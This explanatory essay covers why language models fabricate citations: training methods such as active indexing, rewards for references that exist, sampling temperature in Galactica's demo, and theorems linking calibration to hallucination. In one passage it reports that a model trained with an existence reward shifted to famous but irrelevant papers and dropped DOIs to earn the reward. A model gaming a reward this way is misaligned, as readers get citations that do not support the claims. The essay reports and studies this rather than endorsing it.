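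The training made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity rose in every version, even without identifiers, because lists of facts about fake people don't resemble normal prose. It rose most with an identifier after every sentence. The recitation method raised it less, but still more than training without identifiers.

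### The same idea on real documents

Real documents are long and rarely phrase a fact the way the question does. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and a set of newly written documents about fictional events and places. The collection totalled about 390 million tokens, roughly seventy times the size of the biographies. They used titles as identifiers, and a language model wrote a new title where one was missing, poor or already taken.

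Their baseline, *passive indexing*, places the title at the end of each chunk of text and leaves the model to make the connection. *Active indexing* adds synthetic exercises in both directions:

- From source to fact, a language model writes questions that name a document, with answers based on it. One asks how the television series "Alias Smith and Jones" relates to Jack Arnold's career according to the article "Jack Arnold (director)". The answer is that Arnold directed several episodes. (It also places the series in the 1950s. It ran from 1971 to 1973, so the exercises taught some errors too.)
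- From fact to source, the language model receives related passages from two to four documents and writes a task that combines them, with a title after each claim in the answer. One example explains how chemical treatment makes polypropylene bond with clay. The claim is followed by the title "Study on nonisothermal crystallization of maleic anhydride grafted polypropylene/montmorillonite nanocomposite".

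The exercises added 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the original text. After that came instruction tuning on a few thousand questions with cited answers.

The table below gives citation precision. For the Wikipedia and web questions, which call for long answers, precision is the share of citations whose document supports the claim, as judged by another model. For the arXiv papers and new documents, a citation counts as correct only if it names the document the question came from.

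| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, instruction tuning only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, passive | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
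| Qwen-2.5 3B, passive | 17.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, both directions | 23.9% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

The largest gain over passive indexing is 30.2 points, for the 7B model on arXiv papers. This is a thirteenfold improvement, but two in three citations still have no match. In a check of the new documents, 7% of responses cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one, which the strict scoring counts as a miss.

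The gain is smallest on Wikipedia because the model could already guess many titles. An article about Richard III, for example, is likely to be titled with his name. On the other three sets, passive indexing and the method that had succeeded on the biographies both barely worked. With the title after every fact, the 7B model reached only 2.5% on both the arXiv papers and the new documents.

GPT-4.1 cited worse than the Qwen models, although it scored 52.7% for correct answers on the Wikipedia questions, against 27.6% for the best 7B model. Its zeros in the table are weak evidence of how well it can cite. A language model had made up many of the web titles, so GPT-4.1 could not have learned them. It also had to write its references freely, while the software restricted the Qwen models to titles in the collection. The comparison suggests that answering correctly and naming the source are separate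 abilities, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would cite after the same training.

### Why exercises work better than repetition

Further tests on the new documents alone help explain the difference. Huang and colleagues gave the 7B model various clues and had it pick the right title. With extra passes through the original text, the passively trained model picked correctly 74.6% of the time when given the full document, but only 6.6% when given a question and its correct answer. For the actively trained model, the figures were 95.2% and 66.4%. Repetition had taught the passively trained model to finish a familiar document, but not to recognise a fact in other words, as citing requires.

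Adding more exercises kept raising precision up to the most the team tried, when the synthetic text was 16 times the length of the original. Rewording the documents helped less, so the gain did not come from variety alone. The quality of the exercises also mattered. With Llama 3 8B, exercises written by GPT-4.1-mini gave a precision of 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for a somewhat larger set from a cheaper 3B model.

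Titles contain clues, so the model might pick whichever title is closest to the question. To test this, the team measured how similar each question and answer was to every title. The right title ranked 208th out of 6,822 on average, so guessing by similarity would work poorly. The clues help, but the model keeps most of its performance without them. Precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the closest and 40.0% when it was among the most distant.

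Some of the errors come from titles. When asked how Boston was narrowing its digital divide, a model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title sounds relevant, but the document doesn't contain the claim, which came from a document about Boston's infrastructure plans. Other errors are harder to explain. One response gave an accurate account of why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document on the far right in Canada three times to support it.

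Training on a narrow collection also harmed the model's general abilities. After training on the new documents alone, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 54.3 with passive indexing and to 26.5 with active indexing. Training on the same documents without any titles raised it to 32.2, so the titles were not the main cause. Accuracy on general trivia, measured after further training on that task, fell from 56.0% to about 50% in all versions.

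### Titles and numbers again

Huang and colleagues chose titles as identifiers after a preliminary test on arXiv papers. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on papers, each followed by an identifier, then showed it the text of a paper and had it rank the possible identifiers by probability. The model ranked the right identifier first for 53.3% of papers when the identifiers were titles, 27% to 32% when they were labels made of subject keywords, and 2.0% when they were meaning-based numbers like those Tay and colleagues had used.

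This agrees with Galactica's comparison, in which, for the rarest methods, titles were right nearly eight times as often as codes. But the two tests measure different abilities. Galactica was given only a name and had to write the reference itself, while the Llama model was given the whole paper and only had to rank existing identifiers. A paper's text contains many of the words in its title, and even before training on these papers, the model ranked the right title first for 9.7% of them and in the top ten for 46.3%. So the 53.3% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would cite the right paper in an answer.

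Numbers did surprisingly badly here, given that random digits had worked almost as well as surnames in the biography experiment. The difference may come from how often the model saw each identifier. The biography experiment repeated each document's identifier about 120 times, once after each of roughly four sentences, in three shuffled copies, over ten passes. An arXiv paper in the preliminary test probably appeared with its number only a few times. Galactica's codes also caught up with titles once a paper had hundreds of mentions. If repetition is the explanation, a model can memorise a code but needs far more repetitions than for a title. The studies differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

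### Rewarding references that exist

All the training described so far shows the model correct citations and makes them more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The program can easily check whether a reference exists by looking it up.

Some recent systems reward citations but let the model search first. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4B model to search for papers and then choose one it has found. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards citations that lead to a stored snippet. Neither requires the model to produce a reference from memory. Other work targets recall from memory but rewards facts rather than references. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, covers short factual answers given without search or written reasoning.

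In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closer to citing from memory. They trained models on about 170,000 news articles and taught them to write out a relevant passage, with its title, before answering. The models generate the passage from their weights, without searching. The reward is higher when the answer is correct and when the generated title and passage overlap more with the true ones. For an 8B model, reinforcement learning raised answer accuracy from 28.4% to 35.1%. Without the reward for the right title and passage, accuracy reached only 32.2%, so practice at recalling the source seems to help the model use what it knows. These figures don't measure whether the recalled sources were correct. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may distort a passage as it recalls it, and they suggest external checks wherever exact citation matters.

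A Stanford course project from 2026 tested the reward for existence directly. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer medical questions with references and checked each one against Crossref and OpenAlex, another large index of publications. The score for an answer was

R = (N_valid − 2 × N_invalid) / N − 0.1 × k/|S|

where N is the number of references, |S| is the number of sentences and k is the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1. With two real references out of eight and a citation in every sentence, the score is (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25. To score above zero, an answer needs more than two real references for each fabricated one.

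Before training, 85.5% of the model's references failed the check. After 750 training steps, 76.7% failed, and further training raised the failure rate slightly. The number of references per answer hardly changed, and the number that passed the check rose from 168 to 287 across the test. A larger model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, had a lower failure rate of 68.5% without being trained with the reward.

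The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. It used 40 test questions, with four answers to each, and a single training run per setup. Goyal also picked the best of seven checkpoints by their results on those same 40 questions, which biases the result upward. However, all seven beat the untrained model, and the average reward improved on 30 of the 40 questions, so some improvement is probably real.

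The model may have improved partly by leaving out false DOIs (permanent codes for publications) rather than by recalling more real papers. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14% after training. The checker could reject a reference because its DOI led to a different paper, even if the rest was accurate. In one answer from before training, about irritable bowel syndrome, four of the six rejected references had this fault. One of them credits a 2011 paper on gluten to Biesiekierski, who did publish a well-known gluten trial that year.

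The model also shifted towards famous sources, and mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model offered a title on exactly that subject before training, but better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia afterwards. The reward depended on whether a paper existed and not on whether it was relevant, so choosing well-known papers was a sensible way to earn it. Training of this kind can replace fabricated references with unsupported citations.

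### What a larger collection might change

The same 7B model went from 2.4% to 32.6% on arXiv papers with no change to its architecture and no search. Ordinary chat models therefore cite poorly partly because their training seldom pairs a fact with the document it came from. But neither the biography experiment nor *CitePretrain* measured how often its trained models would fabricate a reference, because both restricted the output to existing identifiers, so their errors are all wrong references or unsupported citations. Only Goyal's small project counted fabrications by a trained model that wrote freely, and more than three-quarters of that model's references still failed.

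Increasing model size gave more encouraging results. With active indexing, precision on the new documents rose from 10.5% at 3 billion parameters to 24.4% at 7 billion and 30.8% at 14 billion. Huang and colleagues did not train larger models, and today's leading models are probably much larger.

The number of documents is a bigger concern. *CitePretrain* covered tens of thousands, whereas Galactica's corpus had 48 million papers. Generative retrieval performed worse relative to ordinary search as collections grew, though that finding is from 2023 and covers models of at most 11 billion parameters. *CitePretrain* may show the same problem. Its 7B model had a precision of 46.7% on the new documents when trained on them alone, compared with 24.4% when they were part of the full mixture. Having fewer titles to confuse could explain the difference, but the amount of synthetic text may also have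 differed, so the cause is uncertain.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a large AI company from running a bigger test. The longest *CitePretrain* run took 320 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. Galactica's corpus of 106 billion tokens is about 270 times as large as the one used in that run, so the same recipe would take nearly 90,000 chip-hours for a 7B model, plus the computing needed to generate some 750 billion tokens of exercises. The resulting model would still have practised only on documents in its collection, and it would need further training for every paper published afterwards.

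## What sampling temperature does to a reference

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a website where anyone could ask Galactica for an encyclopedia article, a literature review or lecture notes. Visitors soon found that it sometimes cited papers that did not exist and credited them to real scientists. The worst examples spread quickly, and Meta took the demo down within three days.

Taylor thinks many people were wrong to conclude that generated citations don't work. In the 2024 interview, he told Lambert that citing had "actually worked really well" and that the demo made up references because the team had raised the sampling temperature to 0.7 to get better prose. In the published transcript, he also says that this came "at the expense of citation accuracy" and that the failure was "more an implementation issue". But both phrases are in square brackets, which usually mark an editor's insertions,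 so they may not be his own words.

Taylor led the project, so he knows how the team set up the demo, but he also has an interest in the model's reputation. He gave Lambert no figures for the effect, and the Galactica paper does not compare citations at different temperatures.

Taylor had explained the launch differently in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. He said that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks", meaning a model with no further training as an assistant, and had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination. He didn't mention temperature there. The two accounts are compatible, because a check could have caught fabricated references whatever their cause. Taylor also told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could discuss why the demo came down, so the references may not be the full reason.

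### The arithmetic

Before picking a token, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

P_T(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Below 1, small probabilities shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the most probable token becomes more probable. As T approaches 0, that token takes all the probability, which is *greedy decoding*. Above 1, improbable tokens become more probable.

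Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 is therefore less random than sampling from the model's own probabilities. Taylor's phrase "turned up" makes sense only if the team normally used a lower setting, perhaps greedy decoding.

Suppose a title has ten tokens, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1. At T = 1 the odds in favour of the right token are 9 to 1. At T = 0.7 they become 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, a probability of 95.8%. The chance of getting all ten tokens right is then 0.958¹⁰, or about 65%.

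| Temperature | Right token at each step | Whole title right | Whole title right if the model prefers the rival at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 95.8% | 65% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 99% | 20% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With these numbers, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the rate of bad titles from one in a hundred to one in three without any change to the weights, so Taylor's explanation is at least arithmetically plausible.

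The last column shows a case where lowering the temperature would fail. At one of the ten steps, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a rival token 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore gets the title wrong every time, while sampling at a moderate temperature sometimes picks the right token at that step. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token at each step more likely to be picked, which helps only if that token is right.

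The example simplifies by giving one wrong token the entire remaining 10%. In practice, that probability is usually spread over many tokens. If ten wrong tokens had 1% each, the whole title would come out right 85% of the time at T = 0.7. At any temperature below 1, the title is least likely to come out right when a single wrong token has all the remaining probability.

Uncertainty also varies within a real title. Once the model has generated the first few words of a famous title, the rest is close to certain, so most of the risk lies at the start and wherever two titles share a word. Finally, the example counts every departure from the title as a failure, although some lead to another real paper.

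### How one token can splice two titles

Two titles from Galactica's citation example show what a single stray token can do. Both papers have Francis Bach as first author:

- "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms"
- "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions"

Suppose the model is writing the title "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms" and has reached "and". The next word should be "Conditional", but "Random" follows "and" in a similar title, "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions", and "Random" happens to be sampled. The program doesn't go back to change it, so the model continues from there. "Feature Expansions, Bach" is an easy continuation, and the finished reference is "On the Equivalence between Herding and Random Feature Expansions,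 Bach".

No such paper exists. Only one token in it was an unlikely choice, and everything after that token was a sensible prediction. The author is real and works on exactly these subjects, much like the fabricated papers that visitors to the demo complained about. (This is an illustration and not a recorded output.)

If the model had picked the wrong word two words earlier, with "Kernel" instead of "Herding" after "On the Equivalence between", the title would have led to the other real paper, and the reference would have been wrong but not fabricated.

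Some IDs are a single token, like the atomic identifiers that Tay and colleagues tested. If every such token stands for a real document, a sampling error can only pick a different real document. Raising the temperature would then produce more wrong references but no fabricated ones. Galactica's alphanumeric IDs were probably several tokens long, so one wrong character could still produce a code that belonged to no paper.

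### Why prose needs some randomness

Greedy decoding would avoid these slips, but it tends to produce bad writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that always choosing the most probable text tends to lead to repetition, and each repetition makes the next one more probable. Human writing regularly uses words that a model would not have ranked first.

Suppose a text gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Honolulu, Hawaii, and continues "He was born in". A model may assign high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", because both words have just appeared, and a little to "Washington". Greedy decoding then repeats the birthplace, while sampling occasionally produces the false "Washington". Both methods can fail to produce the useful continuation, "1961".

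Galactica had the same problem. *API for the GALACTICA model*, the usage guide from Papers with Code, includes an article on multi-head attention that the 6.7-billion-parameter model generated with no sampling settings. Three sentences in a row begin "The multi-head attention mechanism is", and the output breaks off as a fourth begins the same way.

To reduce repetition, the guide suggests *nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed. This method samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The guide's example, a lecture on magnetism generated with p = 0.7, has noticeably more varied sentences.

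Lee, Ping and colleagues measured the cost in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). They had models continue prompts and checked the results against Wikipedia. Nucleus sampling produced more factual errors than greedy decoding, but greedy decoding produced more repetition. They argued that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where the words have to agree with what came before, than at the start, where many continuations would be true. Their *factual-nucleus sampling* therefore reduces p as a sentence goes on:

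pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p falls, and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the nucleus probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. It resets at the start of each sentence. Lee and colleagues found that this method made the text more factual than ordinary nucleus sampling while keeping much of its variety.

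The method would often protect a reference, since references tend to come late in a sentence. But it depends only on position, so it would also make ordinary prose at the end of a long sentence more predictable, and it would not protect a reference near the beginning.

### Results across several temperatures

Newer test results are less clear-cut than the arithmetic. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The models answered questions about documents in their input. Roig's software had generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answers were certain. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

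Temperature had a small effect on accuracy. A temperature of zero gave the best overall score in 54 of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, a model's results at its best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

Roig emphasises that some temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations, and concludes that setting the temperature to zero can make hallucination worse. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it groups three settings together and compares them with one. If temperature made no difference, zero should give the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations, but it did so in 42 of the 90, or 47%.

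That doesn't prove zero is safer, either. Repeated runs at zero give almost the same answers, so averaging them removes less of the random variation, and zero may come out best or worst more often than other temperatures. Individual models also differ. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 7.71% of the trick questions at zero and 9.79% at a temperature of 1, a modest rise in the direction expected from Taylor's account.

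Temperature had its clearest effect on endless repetition. Roig counted answers that reached the length limit, usually because the model was stuck in a loop. The table shows four of the most affected models.

| Model and input length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
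| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Greedy decoding cannot escape a loop once repetition has become the most probable continuation, while random sampling eventually does. Most models hardly looped with inputs of 32,000 tokens. A title is also only a dozen or two tokens long, so looping is a reason to use sampling for long answers but not for references.

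A smaller test found no harm from a higher temperature. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements, and counted false additions such as software that did not exist when the person held the job. Without safeguards, the average number of errors per résumé was 2.48 at a temperature of 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.

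The apparent improvement could be chance, because the average at zero has a margin of error of 1.5 either way. But there is a reason randomness might not hurt here. Most of the errors added another company's cloud services to a job that had not involved them, often because the advertisement listed them. If the false addition is already the model's most likely output, greedy decoding will make it every time, as in the last column of the arithmetic example. With all of the safeguards on, errors rose with temperature from 0.12 per résumé to 0.24, a difference of only three errors in total.

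Neither study asked a model to recall references, so the results may not apply to that task. In Roig's test, the input contained the answer to each ordinary question, so the right token was probably much more likely than any other, and moderate randomness seldom changed the outcome. For the trick questions, the model mainly had to recognise that there was no answer. A model that cites a little-known paper from memory has to get a string of tokens right, often with several plausible candidates at each step. Temperature should matter more for that task, though changing it would often just replace one wrong title with another.

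### Sampling the prose but not the reference

Taylor's account suggests that the demo used one temperature for everything, so the team had to trade better prose against better references. Citation tokens make this trade-off largely unnecessary, because the software can change its settings whenever it reaches one:

1. The program samples the prose at a temperature of 0.7, or with whatever setting reads best.
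2. When the model produces the start token, the program switches to greedy decoding.
3. The model writes the title and surname, with no random choices.
4. When the end token appears, the program goes back to sampling.

Lowering the temperature only inside citation tokens takes a few lines of code, no retraining and almost no extra computation. It is also more precise than factual-nucleus sampling, which uses position in the sentence to estimate where accuracy matters. Most chat models have no citation tokens, so a program would first have to recognise a reference from its format, and the model may already have written part of the reference by then.

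Greedy decoding between the citation tokens would prevent the kind of splice described above, where the right word was the most probable but sampling produced another. It would not prevent a splice where the wrong word is the most probable. If the training data mentions random features far more often than conditional gradients, "Random" might be the most probable word after "Herding and", and the model would then fabricate the same paper every time.

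Greedy decoding can also miss the title to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the model assigns 30% to one title that begins with "On" and 10% each to four titles that begin with "Deep". Greedy decoding picks "Deep" as the first word, because it has a 40% probability, and ends up with a 10% title instead of the 30% one.

Finding the best title for certain would require comparing every possible sequence. *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's course on language processing, explains that the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so people use approximations such as greedy decoding instead. Ten tokens from Galactica's vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences. *Beam search*, a common compromise, keeps several partial titles going at once and would probably find the title beginning with "On" in this example.

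Other errors occur before the reference begins. If the sampled prose makes a false claim and then opens a reference, decoding the reference greedily can at best yield a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The token that starts a reference is also sampled, so a higher temperature may lead the model to cite in odd places or leave a claim without a reference.

### What Galactica's released code did

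The team's published software package does not seem to have used this remedy. Every example in the Papers with Code usage guide applies one decoding setting to the whole output, and none changes it between the citation tokens. If nucleus sampling were switched on for a lecture, any reference in it would be sampled in the same way as the prose. This is only indirect evidence about the demo, which ran on Meta's website and may have used different code.

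The guide does treat citations and prose differently, though. In an early copy, which still advertises the demo, Papers with Code sets p to 0.7 for the lecture and 0.6 for generating a molecule, but uses no sampling setting for the example that predicts a citation. Another citation example uses Hugging Face's software library. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users turn on random sampling with the "do_sample" option, which the example doesn't use. The citation examples therefore appear to use greedy decoding, and anyone who copied them would have avoided the problem that Taylor describes.

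This worked well in one of the guide's outputs. Given a protein sequence and no sampling settings, the model listed some keywords and then cited "Comparative Genomics of 28 Salmonella enterica Isolates: Evidence for CRISPR-Mediated Adaptive Sublineage Evolution", by Fricke. That long title exactly matches a real paper's. But this is an easy case, because the protein records in Galactica's training data probably cite the paper many times. The output is also little evidence of whether the model picks relevant references, since the model made up the question that the reference answers.

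The guide gives 0.7 as the value of p for nucleus sampling, while Taylor gives it as the temperature. In the arithmetic example, a temperature of 0.7 spoils about a third of the titles. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 spoils none, because the right token's probability of 0.9 already exceeds p and the program discards the other token. If the demo used the guide's setting and Taylor mixed up the two when he spoke to Lambert two years later, his explanation is much weaker, because randomness would have affected only the steps where the model's first choice had a probability below 70%. This is a guess, and Taylor may well have remembered correctly.

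### How much temperature can explain

Galactica's comparison of titles with IDs partly tests Taylor's claim. For methods whose papers were mentioned only once in the data, more than half of the title model's answers were fabricated. If the experiment used greedy decoding, temperature can't have caused any of those fabrications.

Taylor and colleagues don't report which decoding method they used for their citation test. The only sampling method they describe is nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, for a test of offensive language that needed 25 different continuations of each prompt. A citation test with one right answer per question doesn't need varied continuations, and researchers usually run such tests with greedy decoding. The usage guide's citation examples also suggest greedy decoding.

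The ID results also suggest that the team sampled with little or no randomness. Random sampling should occasionally put a wrong character into a code, and if most possible codes were unused, the resulting code would usually belong to no paper. But the ID model almost never fabricated a reference to a method, even when it could only guess at the right answer. This isn't proof, because the team didn't describe the format of its codes, and a format with few unused codes would give the same result.

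If the experiment did use sampling, temperature could account for many of the fabrications. In the arithmetic example, sampling at T = 1 introduces errors into 65% of titles even though the right token is the most probable at every step, so the high fabrication rate doesn't rule out temperature as a cause.

How much temperature mattered probably depends on what people asked for. When the model knows a paper well, the right title is its most probable output, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 can only make the result worse. If a visitor asked the demo about a famous method and got a garbled title, the temperature may well have caused the error. For a paper that the training data hardly mention, the most probable output is often already a title that doesn't exist, and greedy decoding would have produced that same title every time.

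Nobody outside Meta can say how the demo's prompts divided between the two cases. Willison quotes Taylor complaining that journalists had asked the model about things outside its field, which suggests that no temperature would have helped with a fair number of the questions. But Meta released the weights of all five models, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same prompts with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.7, then count the fabricated references in each set.

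## What theory says about fabricated references

Sampling temperature affects only how a program picks from a model's probabilities, which come from training. Several theorists have asked whether training must leave some probability on false statements. In the best-known result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that a model with well-fitted probabilities must invent certain kinds of facts at a minimum rate, but they doubt that references are one of those kinds.

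### Calibration

Kalai and Vempala call well-fitted probabilities *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole pieces of information, such as complete references, rather than to tokens.

Suppose a model gives each of 50 references a probability of 0.1%, or 5% in total. The model is calibrated on this group if the 50 references make up 5% of all references in the kind of text it learned from. To be calibrated overall, it has to meet the same condition for every other group of references with equal probabilities.

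A calibrated model can still fabricate references, because calibration depends only on the group's total. Ten of the 50 could be real references that each account for 0.5% of the text, and the other 40 could be fabricated ones that appear nowhere.

Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration. It penalises the model for giving low probability to text that appears, so if the total probability the model gives a group of texts is too low, raising that total reduces the penalty. Kalai and colleagues use this argument to explain why models tend to be calibrated after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

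### Papers with a single mention

A calibrated model can't give every unseen title a probability of zero. If it did, calibration would require that none of those titles ever appear in new text, but some belong to real papers and will appear. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next reference is to a paper absent from the training data.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the training data alone. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of papers with exactly one mention, divided by the total number of mentions. This works because a randomly chosen mention is new relative to all the others only if it is the sole mention of its paper, and the estimate is the probability of choosing such a mention.

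The model then has to spread roughly this much probability over titles it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are real, and plausible inventions vastly outnumber real papers, so nearly all the probability goes to inventions. This gives the bound:

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here M is the once-seen share, C measures how far the model is from calibration (0 means perfectly calibrated), R is the largest possible ratio of true to false items, and n is the number of training documents. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

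The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change. Each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true.
- False items greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, all unseen items are equally likely to be true. A looser version of the theorem allows limited differences.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, since real training data contain errors and real prompts can mislead. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that more realistic conditions might also lower the minimum, for instance if a model learns facts more easily when several appear in one document.

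*Innovation* (2026) points out that, in this framework, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can produce. A fabricated reference that has spread through published papers would therefore count as a fact, and a reference to a real paper that no document mentions would count as a hallucination.

### A toy bibliography

A training set might contain 1,000 references to 400 papers, with 100 of the papers sharing 700 mentions and the other 300 mentioned once each. The once-seen share is 300/1,000, or 30%, so about 30% of new references should be to papers outside the set. If there are 3,000 real papers and a billion plausible invented ones, a calibrated model will write an unseen title about 30% of the time, and almost all of those titles will be fabricated.

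The guaranteed minimum is much lower because 1,000 mentions are a small sample. At 99% confidence, the last term of the bound is √(6 ln 600 / 1,000), or 19.6 percentage points. The term for the ratio of true to false items lowers the minimum by less than 0.1 points, and the table omits it.

| Once-seen share | Estimated fabrication rate | Guaranteed minimum with 1,000 mentions | Guaranteed minimum with 1 million mentions |
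|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | none | 4.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 10.4% | 29.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 40.4% | 59.4% |

These figures assume perfect calibration. A model that only repeated references from its training set would never fabricate one. It would assign no probability to the unseen papers that make up 30% of new references, so its calibration error would be about 30 points and the bound would fall to zero.

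Kalai and Vempala also describe a model that shows the bound can't be much higher. In the toy case, this model would pick one of the 400 known papers at random 70% of the time and a random unseen title the other 30%. It is almost perfectly calibrated and fabricates no more than 30% of its references. But it cites the most famous paper no more often than one with a single mention, so calibration alone doesn't make a model useful.

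In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of the theory. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, a structure similar to a reference. The models predicted each item from the previous one alone, so they could easily splice two records. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows rates below the once-seen share here because calibration worsened as that share rose.

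They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, although the reduction was statistically significant in only six of eight set-ups. AI developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and this result suggests that removing all of them may be a mistake. The tests covered films and short biographies, so it is unclear how much repeating examples would reduce fabricated references.

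### Why references may be an exception

Kalai and Vempala argue that the theorem probably doesn't explain fabricated references, although people often cite it for this. Authors want readers to find their work, so most papers should appear several times in a large training set. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. The once-seen share for references should therefore be low, except for very recent papers. Kalai and Vempala instead suspect limited model capacity, since a model has to store titles alongside everything else it learns. They think changes to pretraining might fix the problem.

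Their premise may be too optimistic, given how rarely Zhong and colleagues found the least cited papers in open training corpora. But the theorem counts mentions rather than papers, and in the toy bibliography, the three-quarters of papers with a single mention account for only 30% of the references. A calibrated model that wrote references in the same mix as its training data would therefore seldom cite an obscure paper. The theorem doesn't cover prompts, though, and users who ask about a narrow topic change that mix.

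Galactica's results suggest that fabrication has causes other than the once-seen share. Its title model still fabricated 15.8% of its answers for methods whose papers had 10 to 24 mentions, and the theorem gives no reason to expect failures on those. A larger or better-trained model might have got them right.

### From judging references to writing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument that also covers capacity. They compare writing valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid, and prove that a calibrated model that judges poorly must also make errors when it writes.

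The judging test is half real examples and half random inventions. An item is classified as real if the model's own probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible inventions, and as invented otherwise.

Suppose a topic has 100 real references and a million plausible inventions, so the cut-off is one in a million. The judge wrongly accepts 10% of the inventions and wrongly rejects 30% of the real references, weighted by how often they appear. Its error rate on the mixed test is 20%. The probabilities then work out as follows:

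1. The 100,000 accepted inventions each have a probability above one in a million. Together they have more than 10%.
2. The rejected real references make up 30% of the real text, so a calibrated model gives the rejected items 30% of its probability in total. At most 100 of these are real, each with a probability of one in a million or less, so almost all of the 30% belongs to inventions.
3. The model therefore fabricates at least about 40% of the time, twice the judge's error rate.

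The general formula is:

fabrication rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − V/E − d

where V is the number of valid items and d is the calibration error at the cut-off. This is only a minimum, so a model that judges perfectly could still fabricate.

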